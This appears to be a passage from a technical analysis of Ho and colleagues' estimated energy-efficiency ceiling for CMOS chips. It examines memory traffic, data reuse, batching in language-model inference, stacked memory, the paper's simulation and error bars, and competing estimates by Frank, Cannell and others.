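The ceiling of 4.7×10^15 operations per joule does not include memory traffic. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that memory accesses also use energy, but they count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit to get a lower bound on wire length. This is legitimate for an upper limit on efficiency, since leaving out some of the energy used can only make the limit too high. But the omission matters a great deal to anyone who reads the ceiling as an estimate of what a chip could achieve.

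The model includes a little DRAM energy, because the 700 watts used to infer the H100's wire length also power its HBM. But at the middle of the paper's ranges, each wire uses about 260 times less energy than in that calculation. Any DRAM energy in the total shrinks by the same factor, as if fetching a bit from DRAM could take only 0.02 picojoules. The paper gives no reason to expect DRAM to become that efficient.

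At 5 picojoules, fetching one bit from DRAM takes as much energy as 23,500 operations at the efficiency ceiling. Fetching a 4-bit number takes as much energy as 94,000 operations.

### How often a chip can reuse a number

Matrix multiplication allows a lot of reuse. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes 2n³ operations and involves only 3n² numbers, including the results, or 2n/3 operations per number. But to exploit this fully, a chip has to keep numbers in fast memory until it has finished with them, and the matrices may not fit.

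Hong and Kung proved in 1981 that limited fast memory makes extra traffic unavoidable. If the fast memory holds S numbers, the traffic must be at least proportional to n³/√S.

A simple method shows where the square root comes from. The chip keeps a square block of running sums in fast memory, √S on a side. To update every sum once, it fetches √S numbers from a column of the first matrix and √S from a row of the second. Multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other takes S multiply-accumulates, or 2S operations. Dividing by the 2√S words fetched gives √S operations per word.

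Hong and Kung did not determine the constant, but later proofs showed that no order of work can beat this method by more than a negligible amount. Each multiply-accumulate can be represented as a unit cube at position (i, j, k) in a larger block. It multiplies entry (i, k) of the first matrix by entry (k, j) of the second and adds the product to sum (i, j). The numbers that a group of multiply-accumulates needs correspond to the shadows the group casts on three walls of the block. A solid whose shadows on these walls have areas a, b and c has a volume of at most √(abc).

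The computation can be divided into stages, with the chip fetching 2S words in each. The chip has at most S words in fast memory when a stage begins, so it can use at most 3S words in that stage, and a + b + c ≤ 3S. (This counts the running sums as numbers that the chip must fetch, which changes little when the sums are long.) The product abc is largest when all three areas equal S, so the stage can contain at most S^(3/2) multiply-accumulates, or 2S^(3/2) operations. Dividing by the 2S words fetched gives √S operations per word again.

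Google's AI chips reach this bound with a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units that pass numbers to their neighbours (Jouppi 2025, *Architectures for the AI Era*). The grid holds 65,536 weights. In each step, 256 inputs enter, 256 sums leave, and the units do 131,072 operations. That is 256 operations per word moved, the square root of the number of weights held. Jouppi reports that such arrays reuse fetched data more than 100 times and cut the overhead energy of each computation by more than a factor of ten.

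### An example with 50 megabytes

The H100 has 50 megabytes of shared cache, enough for 10^8 four-bit numbers. The bound then allows 10^4 operations for each number fetched from DRAM. Fetching a 4-bit number takes 20 picojoules, so DRAM alone costs

20 pJ ÷ 10^4 = 2 fJ

per operation. This caps efficiency at 5×10^14 operations per joule, about a tenth of the ceiling. With the 0.21 femtojoules that the ceiling allows for switching and wires, the total is 2.2 femtojoules, or 4.5×10^14 operations per joule.

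A real chip could come close to this much reuse in a large language model, which multiplies the numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) by one layer's weights after another. A layer with a 10^4 by 10^4 weight matrix would just fill the 50 megabytes. For each token, 10^4 numbers come in, 10^4 go out, and the chip does 2×10^8 operations, which is again 10^4 per number moved. To achieve this, the chip must round its results to four bits before sending them out. If it held running sums instead of weights, reuse would fall to about 4,000 operations per number, because each sum needs about 24 bits and only 17 million would fit.

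For DRAM energy to fall to 0.21 femtojoules per operation, the same as everything else combined, the chip would have to use each number it fetches in 94,000 operations. By the √S rule, this requires 8.8×10^9 4-bit words of fast memory, or 4.4 gigabytes. Even then, the chip would reach only half the efficiency ceiling, because DRAM would double the total energy per operation.

The bound applies to one matrix multiplication at a time, so a chip could get around it by holding several layers' weights at once. With room for ten layers, it could pass each token through all ten before sending anything back to DRAM, getting ten times the reuse from ten times the memory. When running a trained model on many tokens at once, such a chip could in principle bring DRAM energy down to the energy used for everything else with about 0.5 gigabytes of memory, not counting the traffic for the attention step.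 Training benefits less because it normally saves each layer's results to compute corrections to the weights later. Writing those results to DRAM takes energy, and recomputing them instead takes extra arithmetic.

Large on-chip memories also use a lot of energy. If the square-root pattern in *LLMET*'s figures continues, 4.4 gigabytes of SRAM would use about 5 picojoules per bit, the same as DRAM. It would save energy only with a smaller memory between it and the arithmetic circuits, and perhaps an even smaller one closer to them.

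At every level of memory, the energy of a fetch is likewise divided by the number of operations done with the fetched number. Fetching a 4-bit number from 40 megabytes of SRAM takes 2 picojoules. If a systolic array then does 256 operations with it, the SRAM uses nearly 8 femtojoules per operation, about four times as much as the DRAM in the example. Reducing this to 2 femtojoules would require about half a megabyte of storage right beside the arithmetic units.

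However, on-chip memory should improve along with the wires on the processor. With the shorter wires, lower capacitance and 0.24 volts at the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, the 8 femtojoules would fall below 0.1. Memory might not work at that voltage, because its cells become unstable when the voltage is low. At 0.55 volts, the lowest voltage at which the memory on Intel's test processor ran, the energy would be about 0.3 femtojoules, still more than the ceiling allows for the whole operation.

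### Generating text for one user

Language models run in two phases that differ greatly in how much they reuse each weight. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that in the first phase, prefill, the model processes the entire prompt at once. It uses each weight for all the prompt's tokens, much as in training. In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time and needs all its weights again for each token.

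When a chip generates text for a single user, it uses each weight it fetches for only one multiply-accumulate per token. Fetching the weight takes 20 picojoules and supports two operations, or 10 picojoules each, so efficiency cannot exceed 10^11 operations per joule. That is 47,000 times below the ceiling and well below the 1.4×10^12 that the H100 reaches today with 16-bit numbers.

Reading all 35 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion four-bit weights from memory takes 1.4 joules per token. At the efficiency ceiling, the arithmetic for each token would take 30 microjoules. Making the arithmetic more efficient would have no noticeable effect on this user's electricity consumption.

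Adiletta and colleagues measured the effect on the H100. Large 16-bit matrix multiplications used about 1 picojoule per operation, while small batches used 10 to 1,000 times as much. HBM accounted for only 30% to 50% of the energy at small batch sizes. Moving data across the large die wasted more. In one text-generation test, the chips used only 32% of their memory bandwidth. So the cap of 10^11 is optimistic for present hardware.

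### What batching recovers

Serving many users together reduces the energy spent fetching weights for each token. If a chip generates the next token for B users at once, it can fetch each weight once and use it B times.

| Users served together | Operations per weight fetched | DRAM energy per operation, weights only | Resulting cap, operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 pJ | 10^11 |
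| 32 | 64 | 0.31 pJ | 3.2×10^12 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 fJ | 10^14 |
| 47,000 | 94,000 | 0.21 fJ | 4.7×10^15 |

Users wait longer for each token as the batch grows, so companies can't increase it indefinitely. Models that use only some of their weights on each token also need larger batches. Mixtral has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion on any one token, and which ones it uses varies from token to token. A large batch uses nearly all 46.7 billion, so Mixtral needs about 3.6 times as many users to reuse each weight as often as a model that uses all its weights on every token.

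Batching does not reduce how much of the key-value cache the chip must read per token. This cache is a record of the earlier tokens in a conversation, which the model reads through attention to generate each new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so the chip must read every cache in the batch at every step. Patel and Singh conclude that memory bandwidth limits attention during text generation at any batch size.

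By their figures, LLaMA-3 70B's key-value cache for 4,096 tokens of text takes up 1.3 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, or a quarter of that in 4-bit numbers. Reading the 4-bit cache from DRAM takes 13 millijoules per new token. When about 100 users share each fetch of the weights, each user's share of the energy for that fetch is the same. With more users, reading the caches takes more energy than fetching the weights, and efficiency levels off at roughly 10^13 operations per joule. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is 32 times larger and the limit is near 10^12, even counting the additional operations that attention performs on the longer text.

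LLaMA-3 already saves energy on these fetches because groups of eight attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) share the same cached numbers. In older models each head had its own, so each cached number was used in only two operations per token, like a weight when the chip serves a single user. Patel and Singh describe a newer method that compresses the cache about tenfold. Improving the model's design may therefore reduce this part of the energy more than improving the chip.

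Another option is to keep all the weights in SRAM, spread over many chips. According to Adiletta and colleagues, a large model needs hundreds of Groq's SRAM-based chips, and a 70-billion-weight model needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM. SRAM also leaks current when idle, and *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that enlarging it significantly raises static energy.

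Even without leakage, moving the weights from SRAM to the arithmetic units takes energy. The smallest caches in Horowitz's table used about 0.16 picojoules per bit. At that rate, generating text for one user would use about 0.3 picojoules per operation, which is about a thirtieth of the energy needed with DRAM but more than a thousand times the energy per operation at the ceiling.

### How far DRAM energy could fall

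In the 50-megabyte example, DRAM would use as much energy as everything else counted in the ceiling if it delivered each bit for 0.53 picojoules, about a tenth of the 5 picojoules assumed so far.

SK hynix, the Korean memory maker, says its HBM4 is more than 40% more power-efficient than the previous generation, according to TeckNexus' *SK hynix HBM4*. A 40% gain would bring the H200's measured 6.9 picojoules down to about 4.9. But in Olgun and colleagues' model, HBM4's lower voltages save at most 6% per bit relative to HBM3E at full speed, partly because faster operation uses more energy. SK hynix's figure could still be right, but only if the gain comes from manufacturing improvements, which the model leaves out.

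The interface on the processor is improving faster, though it was never the main use of energy in fetching data from memory. Figures from the chip-design company GUC, reported in Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*, work out to 0.63 picojoules per bit for HBM3E and 0.38 for HBM4E.

Moving data along the wires inside a memory stack takes energy, and smaller memories have shorter wires. Adiletta and colleagues propose an HBM stack with only 768 megabytes, compared with 48 gigabytes in a large HBM3E stack. By their model it would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3E, at 1.8 times the price per gigabyte. By their figures, row activation takes 0.18 picojoules per bit and the interface 0.25, for a total of 0.43. Staying within 0.53 would leave 0.10 for moving the bit inside the stack, which is enough for only half a millimetre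 of wire and no vertical connections, and so is unrealistic for anything resembling present HBM.

Agarwal and colleagues report that an adiabatic memory was about 85 times more energy-efficient than standard designs in tests. It recovers energy in the same way as the reversible circuits that the ceiling excludes. The extra circuitry has so far made this method impractical for logic, but the overhead is smaller in memory because an array repeats the same structure many times.

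If all of DRAM's energy fell 85-fold, fetching a bit would take 0.06 picojoules, and memory would add only about 0.02 femtojoules per operation in the 50-megabyte example. But the tested circuit recycled the energy used to drive the memory's rows, and row activation accounts for only 12% of HBM's energy. A saving as large as 85-fold would require extending the method to the wires that carry the data. A chip that did this would also fall outside Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS.

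### Putting memory on top of logic

Stacking memory directly on the processor shortens the distance data travels without changing how the circuits work. Ma and Patterson estimate that placing the arithmetic in the bottom die of an HBM stack would cut the power of data movement by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth. At 1.7 to 2.5 picojoules per bit, the 50-megabyte example would use 0.7 to 1 femtojoule per operation, and DRAM alone would limit efficiency to between 1×10^15 and 1.5×10^15 operations per joule, still several times below the ceiling.

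Heat is the main obstacle to stacking chips, since a stack has less surface for cooling the same amount of circuitry. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage. This would slow text generation only slightly, because it needs little arithmetic for each number fetched. A chip designed for maximum energy efficiency would run slowly at low voltage anyway.

Chip makers could also build memory in thin layers directly above the transistors. *LLMET* models such a memory with two-transistor cells and estimates that 4 gigabytes of it would use 0.98 picojoules per bit, far less than SRAM of that size. That capacity is nearly the 4.4 gigabytes needed for DRAM energy to equal the rest of the energy. With 50 megabytes of SRAM between the layered memory and the arithmetic, the layered memory would add 0.4 femtojoules per operation and the remaining DRAM traffic about 0.2.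 The total of 0.6 femtojoules corresponds to 1.6×10^15 operations per joule, excluding the SRAM's energy.

Data travels the shortest distance when the arithmetic is done inside the memory die. Ma and Patterson say this gives five to ten times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, equivalent to 0.5 to 1 picojoule per bit, so the best case just meets the target of 0.53. They still prefer separate dies for data-centre language models, because logic made in a DRAM process is slower and uses more power, and because programmers would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Ho and colleagues exclude computing inside memory from their ceiling.

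Results from such designs have been uneven. UPMEM, a company that sells memory modules with built-in processors, reported that a 64-bit operation took 170 picojoules instead of 3,010. An independent evaluation cited in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* found that energy use fell by 11% to 20% on some database operations and rose by 58% on others. *Sangam* (2025) models a chip that places arithmetic beside DRAM for running language models. Activating and reading the DRAM still used most of the energy, while computation and communication together used about 5% to 20%. Even at 0.5 picojoules per bit, generating text for a single user would use a picojoule per operation, about as much as the H100 uses for a 16-bit operation on large matrices.

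## Combining the terms into one ceiling

No theorem sets a maximum efficiency for a whole computer the way Carnot's does for heat engines. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni pointed this out in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, noting that physicists have studied the limits of single switches in depth. Ho and colleagues use a simulation instead. They give every factor in the switching and wire terms a range, draw values at random from the ranges, and look at the resulting spread of ceilings.

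### From ranges to a distribution

| Factor | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7×10^-19 J |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

The draws are log-uniform, so a factor is as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. This distribution suits a factor whose order of magnitude is known only roughly. Its median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends.

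In each round, the simulation multiplies the first two factors to get the switching energy and the other four, with the voltage squared, to get the wire energy. It adds the two energies and inverts the sum.

Ho and colleagues suspect that capacitance, wire length and voltage depend on one another, but they don't know how strongly or in which direction. So they draw the strength of the correlation at random too, as |2X − 1|, where X follows a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at one-half. The strength ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.375. They impose it with a Gaussian copula, which generates correlated bell-curve variables and converts each one to a position within its own range. Half the time they reverse the conversion, because the correlations could have either sign. They call the method ad hoc, but argue that ignoring correlations would make the estimate overconfident.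 If every factor varied independently, high values of some would often cancel low values of others.

The resulting distribution has a geometric mean of 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. By the square rule, the mean corresponds to 2.9×10^14 FP16 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. In their online summary, Ho and colleagues say efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000. That range covers about one standard deviation either side of the mean, so roughly a third of the model's probability lies outside it. Two standard deviations either side of the mean would cover factors of 8 to 5,200.

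### Checking the result by hand

At the middle values, switching uses about 5.2×10^-17 joule per operation and the wires 5.5×10^-17. The sum is 1.07×10^-16 joule, which allows 9.3×10^15 operations per joule, twice the simulated mean.

The simulated mean is lower because a low value for one energy term does not fully offset a high value for the other. If a draw makes the switching energy ten times higher than its middle value and the wire energy ten times lower, the two deviations cancel on a logarithmic scale. But the total energy is about five times higher than with both terms at their middle values, because the switching energy makes up nearly all of it. The same happens when the wire energy is the high one. This effect lowers the mean ceiling, and wider ranges lower it further.

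Treating the logarithm of each term as normally distributed comes close to the published result. If all the factors are independent, the mean is about 5.3×10^15 and the standard deviation is 0.62. With a positive correlation of 0.375 among capacitance, length and voltage, the mean falls to 4.8×10^15 and the standard deviation rises to 0.69.

This agreement helps settle a discrepancy in the paper. Ho and colleagues print a range of 1.5×10^13 to 1.3×10^18 operations per joule for wires alone, but the ends of the four ranges give those numbers only if the voltage is not squared. A farad times a volt is a coulomb, so the printed figures are in operations per coulomb. The formula as stated, with V², gives 2.4×10^13 to 1.3×10^19 operations per joule.

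The error probably didn't affect the simulation. When the paper compares leakage with other energy uses, its most optimistic figure for wires is 10^19 operations per joule, which requires squaring the voltage. The central value also suggests that the simulation squared the voltage, since leaving it unsquared would lower the mean to a little over 2×10^15.

### Where the factor of 200 comes from

Applying the wire formula to the H100 shows how much each factor would have to improve. The chip uses 0.7 picojoule per FP16 operation, equivalent to 44 femtojoules per four-bit operation by the square rule. With Ho and colleagues' present-day values, the formula gives the same energy if a four-bit operation takes about 920 switches, which is the H100's 148,000 transistors per FP16 operation, with 10% of them active, divided by 16.

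| Factor | H100 | Middle of the range | Energy falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage (squared) | 1 V | 0.245 V | 17 |
| Wire length per switch | 240 nm | 49 nm | 4.9 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm | 3.2 |
| Switches per operation | 920 | 300 | 3.1 |
| All four | 44 fJ | 0.055 fJ | 800 |

Adding a switching term of about the same size lowers the estimate from 800 to about 410, and accounting for the spread lowers it to 207.

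Voltage contributes slightly more than wire length and capacitance combined. Its share depends on the assumption that the H100 runs at 1 volt. At a more realistic 0.7 volts, the same power would charge 490 nanometres of wire per switch, so voltage would account for a factor of 8 and length for a factor of 10, but the total would stay the same.

The energy per switch, including wires, also shows the size of the task. D'Souza, Biswas and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-efficient switching of nanomagnets for computing*, divided the 91 watts of a 2015 Intel processor by the number of times its transistors switch each second, assuming 10% activity, and got 130 attojoules per switch. The same calculation gives 48 attojoules for the H100, which is 2.7 times less. At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, a switch and its wire together use 0.36 attojoule, 130 times less than the H100.

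Chip makers have been slow to lower the voltage. *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS* (Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz, 1997) modelled energy and delay together and found that the best supply voltage for the transistors of the time was below 0.5 volts. Nearly thirty years later, 0.7 volts is still typical. The newest processes do better at low voltage. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC says its 2-nanometre process gives substantially more performance per watt below 0.6 volts (Lammers, *Semiconductor Digest*). So the top of the voltage range is already achievable.

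About 60% of the voltages in the simulation are below 0.3 volts. Ordinary transistors can work at such voltages, as they did in Intel's experimental core at 0.28 volts, but only very slowly. According to Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era*, good performance below 0.3 volts will require new kinds of transistor, and the candidates include tunnel, ferroelectric and negative-capacitance devices.

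The required improvements in wires also look large compared with recent progress. Intel (2024) reported up to 25% less capacitance between ruthenium wires formed by etching the metal instead of filling trenches with it. Reaching the middle value would take four successive cuts of that size. TSMC's 2-nanometre process reduced capacitance by up to 20%, but only in the layers that connect the transistors to the main wiring.

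The middle wire length also requires a gate pitch of about 10 nanometres. The industry's roadmap, IRDS (2020), projects that the pitch will stop shrinking at 38 nanometres, because the channel needs about 12 nanometres and the electrical contact about 14. A 10-nanometre pitch would therefore leave less space for the whole transistor than the roadmap reserves for the contact.

With the middle values, transistors and wires also use equal amounts of energy, which would reverse a long trend. Zhirnov and colleagues compared the roadmap's switching energy for a single transistor with the power of real processors per active transistor. In chips from the 65- to 22-nanometre generations, transistor switching used only about 20% to 30% of the energy, and wires and leakage used the rest. The researchers expected the switching share to fall further. For the split between transistors and wires to return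 to half and half, wires would have to improve much faster than transistors from now on.

### The ceiling with the roadmap's values

If wires and voltage improve only as far as the roadmap projects, with 0.6 volts, 190 nanometres of wire per switch and an unchanged 2 picofarads per centimetre, 300 switches use

2×10^-10 F/m × 1.9×10^-7 m × 300 × (0.6 V)² ≈ 4.1×10^-15 J

in wires. Adding the middle value for switching changes this by about 1%. The ceiling is then about 2.4×10^14 four-bit operations per joule, some 11 times the H100's equivalent efficiency and a twentieth of the published central value. It lies almost two standard deviations below that value, so the simulation gives only about a 3% chance that the true ceiling is so low.

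Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes the transistors run close to the noise limit. A state-of-the-art gate with a capacitance of 64 attofarads dissipates 23 attojoules at 0.6 volts, so 300 switches would use 6.9 femtojoules. Adding the energy used by the wires limits the chip to about 9×10^13 operations per joule, four times the efficiency of the H100. Most of that gain would come from using fewer switches per operation. The IRDS roadmap forecast that the energy per switch would fall by an average of only 11% per generation over six generations from 2020 to 2034.

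The industry's roadmap is a poor guide to a physical limit, since it covers about fifteen years and reflects what manufacturers expect to build. It was also badly wrong about leakage in the early 2000s. But the 2020 edition says that after 2026 no solutions to the power problem remain except transistors with a steeper switch, and that most of the candidates are slower than CMOS at normal voltage. Someone who accepts that judgement should assign a probability much higher than 3% to a ceiling in the low 10^14s.

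### Counting electrons

The simulation lets the energy of a switch and the supply voltage vary independently, although physics ties them together. Moving a charge Q through a voltage V turns QV of energy into heat, so the number of electrons in one switch is the energy divided by V and by the charge of an electron. At the lowest switching energy and the highest voltage in the ranges, this is

3×10^-20 J ÷ (0.6 V × 1.6×10^-19 C) ≈ 0.3.

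A transistor cannot switch by moving a third of an electron. When the values are drawn independently, about 11% of the combinations imply moving less than one electron per switch, and about half imply fewer than five. The Intel processor that D'Souza and colleagues studied moved about 670 electrons per switch.

Discarding the impossible combinations would hardly change the central value, because they all have fairly high voltages, at which the wires use most of the energy anyway. A more serious problem is that the range for energy per switch includes a large improvement in transistor capacitance that is not listed as a separate assumption in the model. At the middle values of 0.245 volts and 1.7×10^-19 joule per switch, the capacitance would have to be 2.9 attofarads, 22 times less than a state-of-the-art gate has today. With today's 64 attofarads at that voltage, switching alone would limit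 the chip to 8.7×10^14 operations per joule.

D'Souza and colleagues used an electron count to estimate how far transistors could improve. They reasoned that a switch should move about ten times the charge that thermal noise moves. Assuming a gate capacitance of 1 femtofarad, they put the noise at about 12 electrons and the minimum for a switch at about 100. Moving 100 electrons as quickly as the Intel chip moved 670 would take about 180 millivolts and 2.8 attojoules. They concluded that FinFETs are unlikely to get much below 1 attojoule, which is the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

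Their minimum is too high for a small gate. The Intel chip's 670 electrons at 1.2 volts imply a capacitance of about 90 attofarads, not 1,000, and the charge moved by noise shrinks with the square root of the capacitance. A tenfold margin would then need fewer than 40 electrons. In fact, moving ten times the noise charge √(CkT) always gives

CV² = Q²/C = 100 kT,

or 0.4 attojoule, whatever the capacitance. That is within Ho and colleagues' range, about 2.4 times the middle, and equals the reliability floor in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*.

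Only the part of the argument about speed still holds. D'Souza and colleagues held the clock at 4 gigahertz and assumed that the voltage could fall in proportion to the charge. That is optimistic, because current falls exponentially once the voltage drops below the threshold. A switch could use 0.4 attojoule, but not at the speed of today's processors.

### What the error bars cover

The factor of five reflects uncertainty about the six inputs, given the ranges that Ho and colleagues chose. They aimed for an estimate accurate to an order of magnitude and describe the work as a first pass.

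The central value depends heavily on the chosen ranges, because moving one end of a log-uniform distribution also moves its middle. For example, raising the lower ends to the more defensible 0.5 picofarads per centimetre and 0.2 volts reduces the central value to about 3×10^15. The upper ends, where the model matches the roadmap, stay the same.

Some inputs have no uncertainty range. The model fixes the ratio of wire length to gate pitch at five, but if only 5% of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the ratio is ten and the wire term doubles. The conversion to FP16 treats the square rule as exact, so the factor of 207 should have wider error bars than the four-bit ceiling.

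The simulation also seems to draw the number of switches and the number of wires separately. But with one wire per switch, a design with few switches should also have few wires. Using a single draw for both would raise the central value to about 6×10^15 and the standard deviation to nearly 0.8, because a design with few switches would then save energy in both terms.

Other links between the factors have a known direction, which a symmetrical allowance for correlation can't capture. Moving wires apart lowers their capacitance but makes them longer, so the lowest capacitance and the shortest length are unlikely to occur together. Circuits at very low voltage make more errors, and correcting those errors takes extra switches. Both links make the highest ceilings in the distribution less plausible.

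The error bars leave out memory, leakage and speed. Memory matters most. In the example with 50 megabytes of on-chip memory, DRAM used about ten times as much energy as the ceiling allows for the whole operation. The model has no variable for speed, although a chip at the middle voltage would run far more slowly than an H100.

 The overlap between the switching and wire terms works in the other direction, but by a factor of two at most.

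### What a 50% chance means here

Ho and colleagues conclude that there is a 50% chance that efficiency gains will cease "after another" 207-fold improvement. Their online summary says "before" a roughly 200-fold improvement, which is the better wording. If the physical limit lies below 200 times the H100, progress in CMOS has to stop before it gets there, and the model gives this a probability of about one-half. (Strictly, one-half belongs to the median and not the geometric mean, but for this distribution the two are close.)

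Even if the limit lies above a 200-fold gain, progress could stop before reaching that gain, because manufacturers might find the remaining improvements too expensive or customers might refuse to trade speed for efficiency. So if the distribution is right, the chance that CMOS stops short of a 200-fold gain is at least 50%. The exact chance depends on economics that the model doesn't cover. The claim applies only to CMOS as the paper defines it, so reversible circuits or computing in memory could continue the trend beyond the ceiling.

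It's also doubtful that the distribution describes a strict limit. A limit depends on the lowest value each factor could reach, yet the ranges include values that engineers have already beaten. For example, about 15% of the draws use voltages between 0.46 and 0.6 volts, which can't be the lowest practical ones because Nvidia's experimental chip ran efficiently at 0.46 volts. The ranges also include values that probably no one will reach, such as a gate pitch of 2.5 nanometres. The 50% is best read as the authors' judgement about where progress will stop between these extremes, rather than as a frequency that anyone could check against past cases.

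Later work has sometimes left the uncertainty out of its calculations. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, rounds the central value to 5×10^15 operations per joule and multiplies it by 3.6×10^8 joules per dollar, which corresponds to electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the price Ho and colleagues used. It spreads the result over ten years to set a hard maximum of 10^23 operations per year for each dollar of hardware, 100,000 times the model's starting value. *GATE* reports the standard deviation and warns that other bottlenecks may bind first, but the model uses a single number for the maximum. One standard deviation would move that number by a factor of five, and using 16-bit operations would lower it by a factor of 16.

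*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) errs in the opposite direction. It cites Ho and colleagues, along with an earlier paper, for a CMOS floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation. But Ho and colleagues' central values are 0.2 femtojoules for a four-bit operation and 3.4 for FP16. The closest figure in their paper is the 150 femtojoules they list for the logic of an FP16 operation on chips of the time. A floor of 100 femtojoules would leave the H100 room for only a sevenfold improvement.

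## Other bottom-up estimates of the ceiling

Published limits for digital chips range from about 10^-13 to 3×10^-20 joules per operation, but much of the disagreement comes from authors counting different things as an operation.

### The 100-femtojoule floor

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* cites a second source for the 100-femtojoule floor that it wrongly attributes to Ho and colleagues. The second source, *Efficient reservoir computing with memristors* (Marinella and Agarwal, 2019), is a two-page commentary on circuits built from resistors that retain a memory of past signals.

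The number seems to come from a chart in *Energy Efficient Deep Neural Network Processing*, a 2022 talk by Marinella, Xiao and colleagues. The chart, which they adapted, shows energy per "useful computation" since 1946 and has a label that reads "Digital CMOS Limits?" The slides don't give a calculation or a precision for this limit. They list Apple's A13, a good phone chip of the time, at about 1 picojoule per 8-bit operation, and present analog computing as the way past 10 trillion operations per second per watt, which is 100 femtojoules per operation. So the floor is probably a guess that digital chips could still become about ten times more efficient.

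Digital chips have since gone below this floor. Nvidia's experimental chip used 26 femtojoules per 8-bit operation at 0.46 volts, and Rubin, a full-size product, uses roughly 50 to 65 femtojoules per FP4 operation. The neuromorphic review's own table also includes a digital chip below the floor, Intel's Loihi 2, at 15 trillion operations per second per watt, or 67 femtojoules per operation.

The advantage of analog chips was overstated for a similar reason. Marinella and colleagues compared 12 femtojoules per operation for an analog array with 2,718 for a digital equivalent, a 220-fold advantage. Against Nvidia's chip, which was made on a newer process, the advantage would be about twofold. In *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, Murmann (2021) calculated that 4-bit arithmetic using both analog and digital circuits could reach single-digit femtojoules per operation.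 Nvidia's all-digital chip came close, at 10.5 femtojoules. Analog designs may still be more efficient at large sizes, since Bowen and colleagues (2023) find that the efficiency of analog in-memory computing can rise without limit as the problem and the processor grow.

### Frank's 10 gigaFLOPS per watt

*Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2005) calculates the ceiling from the number of electrons in a signal, about 10,000 in the smallest circuits of the day. Frank argued that each electron needs an energy barrier of about 1 electronvolt, or 40 kT, because otherwise it would leak through transistors that are switched off. A signal therefore carried about 10,000 electronvolts, on the order of a femtojoule, so one joule was enough for 10^15 logic operations. Frank allowed 100,000 of these for one double-precision (64-bit) operation, which gives 10^10 operations per joule,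 or 10 gigaFLOPS per watt. The estimate is for an ideal machine with no overhead beyond the arithmetic.

Ho and colleagues object that the forecast has no error bars, so it is unclear whether later chips are consistent with it, but a rough test is still possible. By 2022 a typical logic signal used about 0.4 femtojoule, so Frank's method would give a maximum of 25 gigaFLOPS per watt for an ideal machine that did nothing but arithmetic. Frank and Edwards list Frontier, the American supercomputer that led the world ranking that year, at 52 gigaFLOPS per watt. This is about twice the maximum, even though Frontier also had to power its memory and network.

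The error probably comes from the figure of 100,000 logic operations. A double-precision multiplier handles 53 significant bits, so by the long-multiplication formula it needs about 93,000 transistors. But if the proportions are the same as in the 4-bit circuit, fewer than 10,000 signals change in each multiplication. The ceiling for 2005 technology would then have been around 100 gigaFLOPS per watt.

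Frank also estimated that ordinary field-effect transistors might get down to about 100 electrons per signal, a hundredfold gain that would bring a double-precision operation to 1 picojoule. Getting to a single electron would gain another factor of 100, but Frank thought this would most likely mean abandoning conventional transistors.

Cooling the chip would not get around these limits, because the heat still has to end up in surroundings at about 300 kelvin. Frank also ruled out error-correcting codes, arguing that the relation between energy and error rate is the same however the bits are encoded. That is slightly too strong, because later work found correction methods that reduce the energy by about a factor of two.

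In 2023 Frank and Edwards estimated that the energy efficiency of the gates in existing chips could improve by a factor of about eight. They put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic at about the energy the human brain uses each time a synapse fires, which they estimated at 29 femtojoules. By their figures, an H100 uses about eight times as much.

Their H100 figure of 253 femtojoules per FP8 operation is wrong. They list 3.96×10^15 operations per second at 700 watts, which is 177 femtojoules per operation (253 would require 1,000 watts). That rate also assumes sparsity. At the dense rate, the chip uses 354 femtojoules per operation, and an eightfold improvement would reduce that to 44.

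Rubin already uses only 100 to 130 femtojoules per FP8 operation, about a third of the H100's energy, and better gates explain only part of that gain. A limit calculated by scaling up an existing chip assumes that chip's design, so better designs can exceed it.

### Cannell's wire tiles

Jacob Cannell's estimate of about 10^-15 joule per operation is based on the energy used by wires. Cannell made it for comparison with the human brain in the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, which examines how close the brain comes to the physical limits of computing.

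Cannell divides a wire into tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. In this model, moving a bit across each tile takes the energy needed for one reliable signal. At 1 electronvolt per tile, this comes to roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what real wires use. Cannell takes the match as support for the model.

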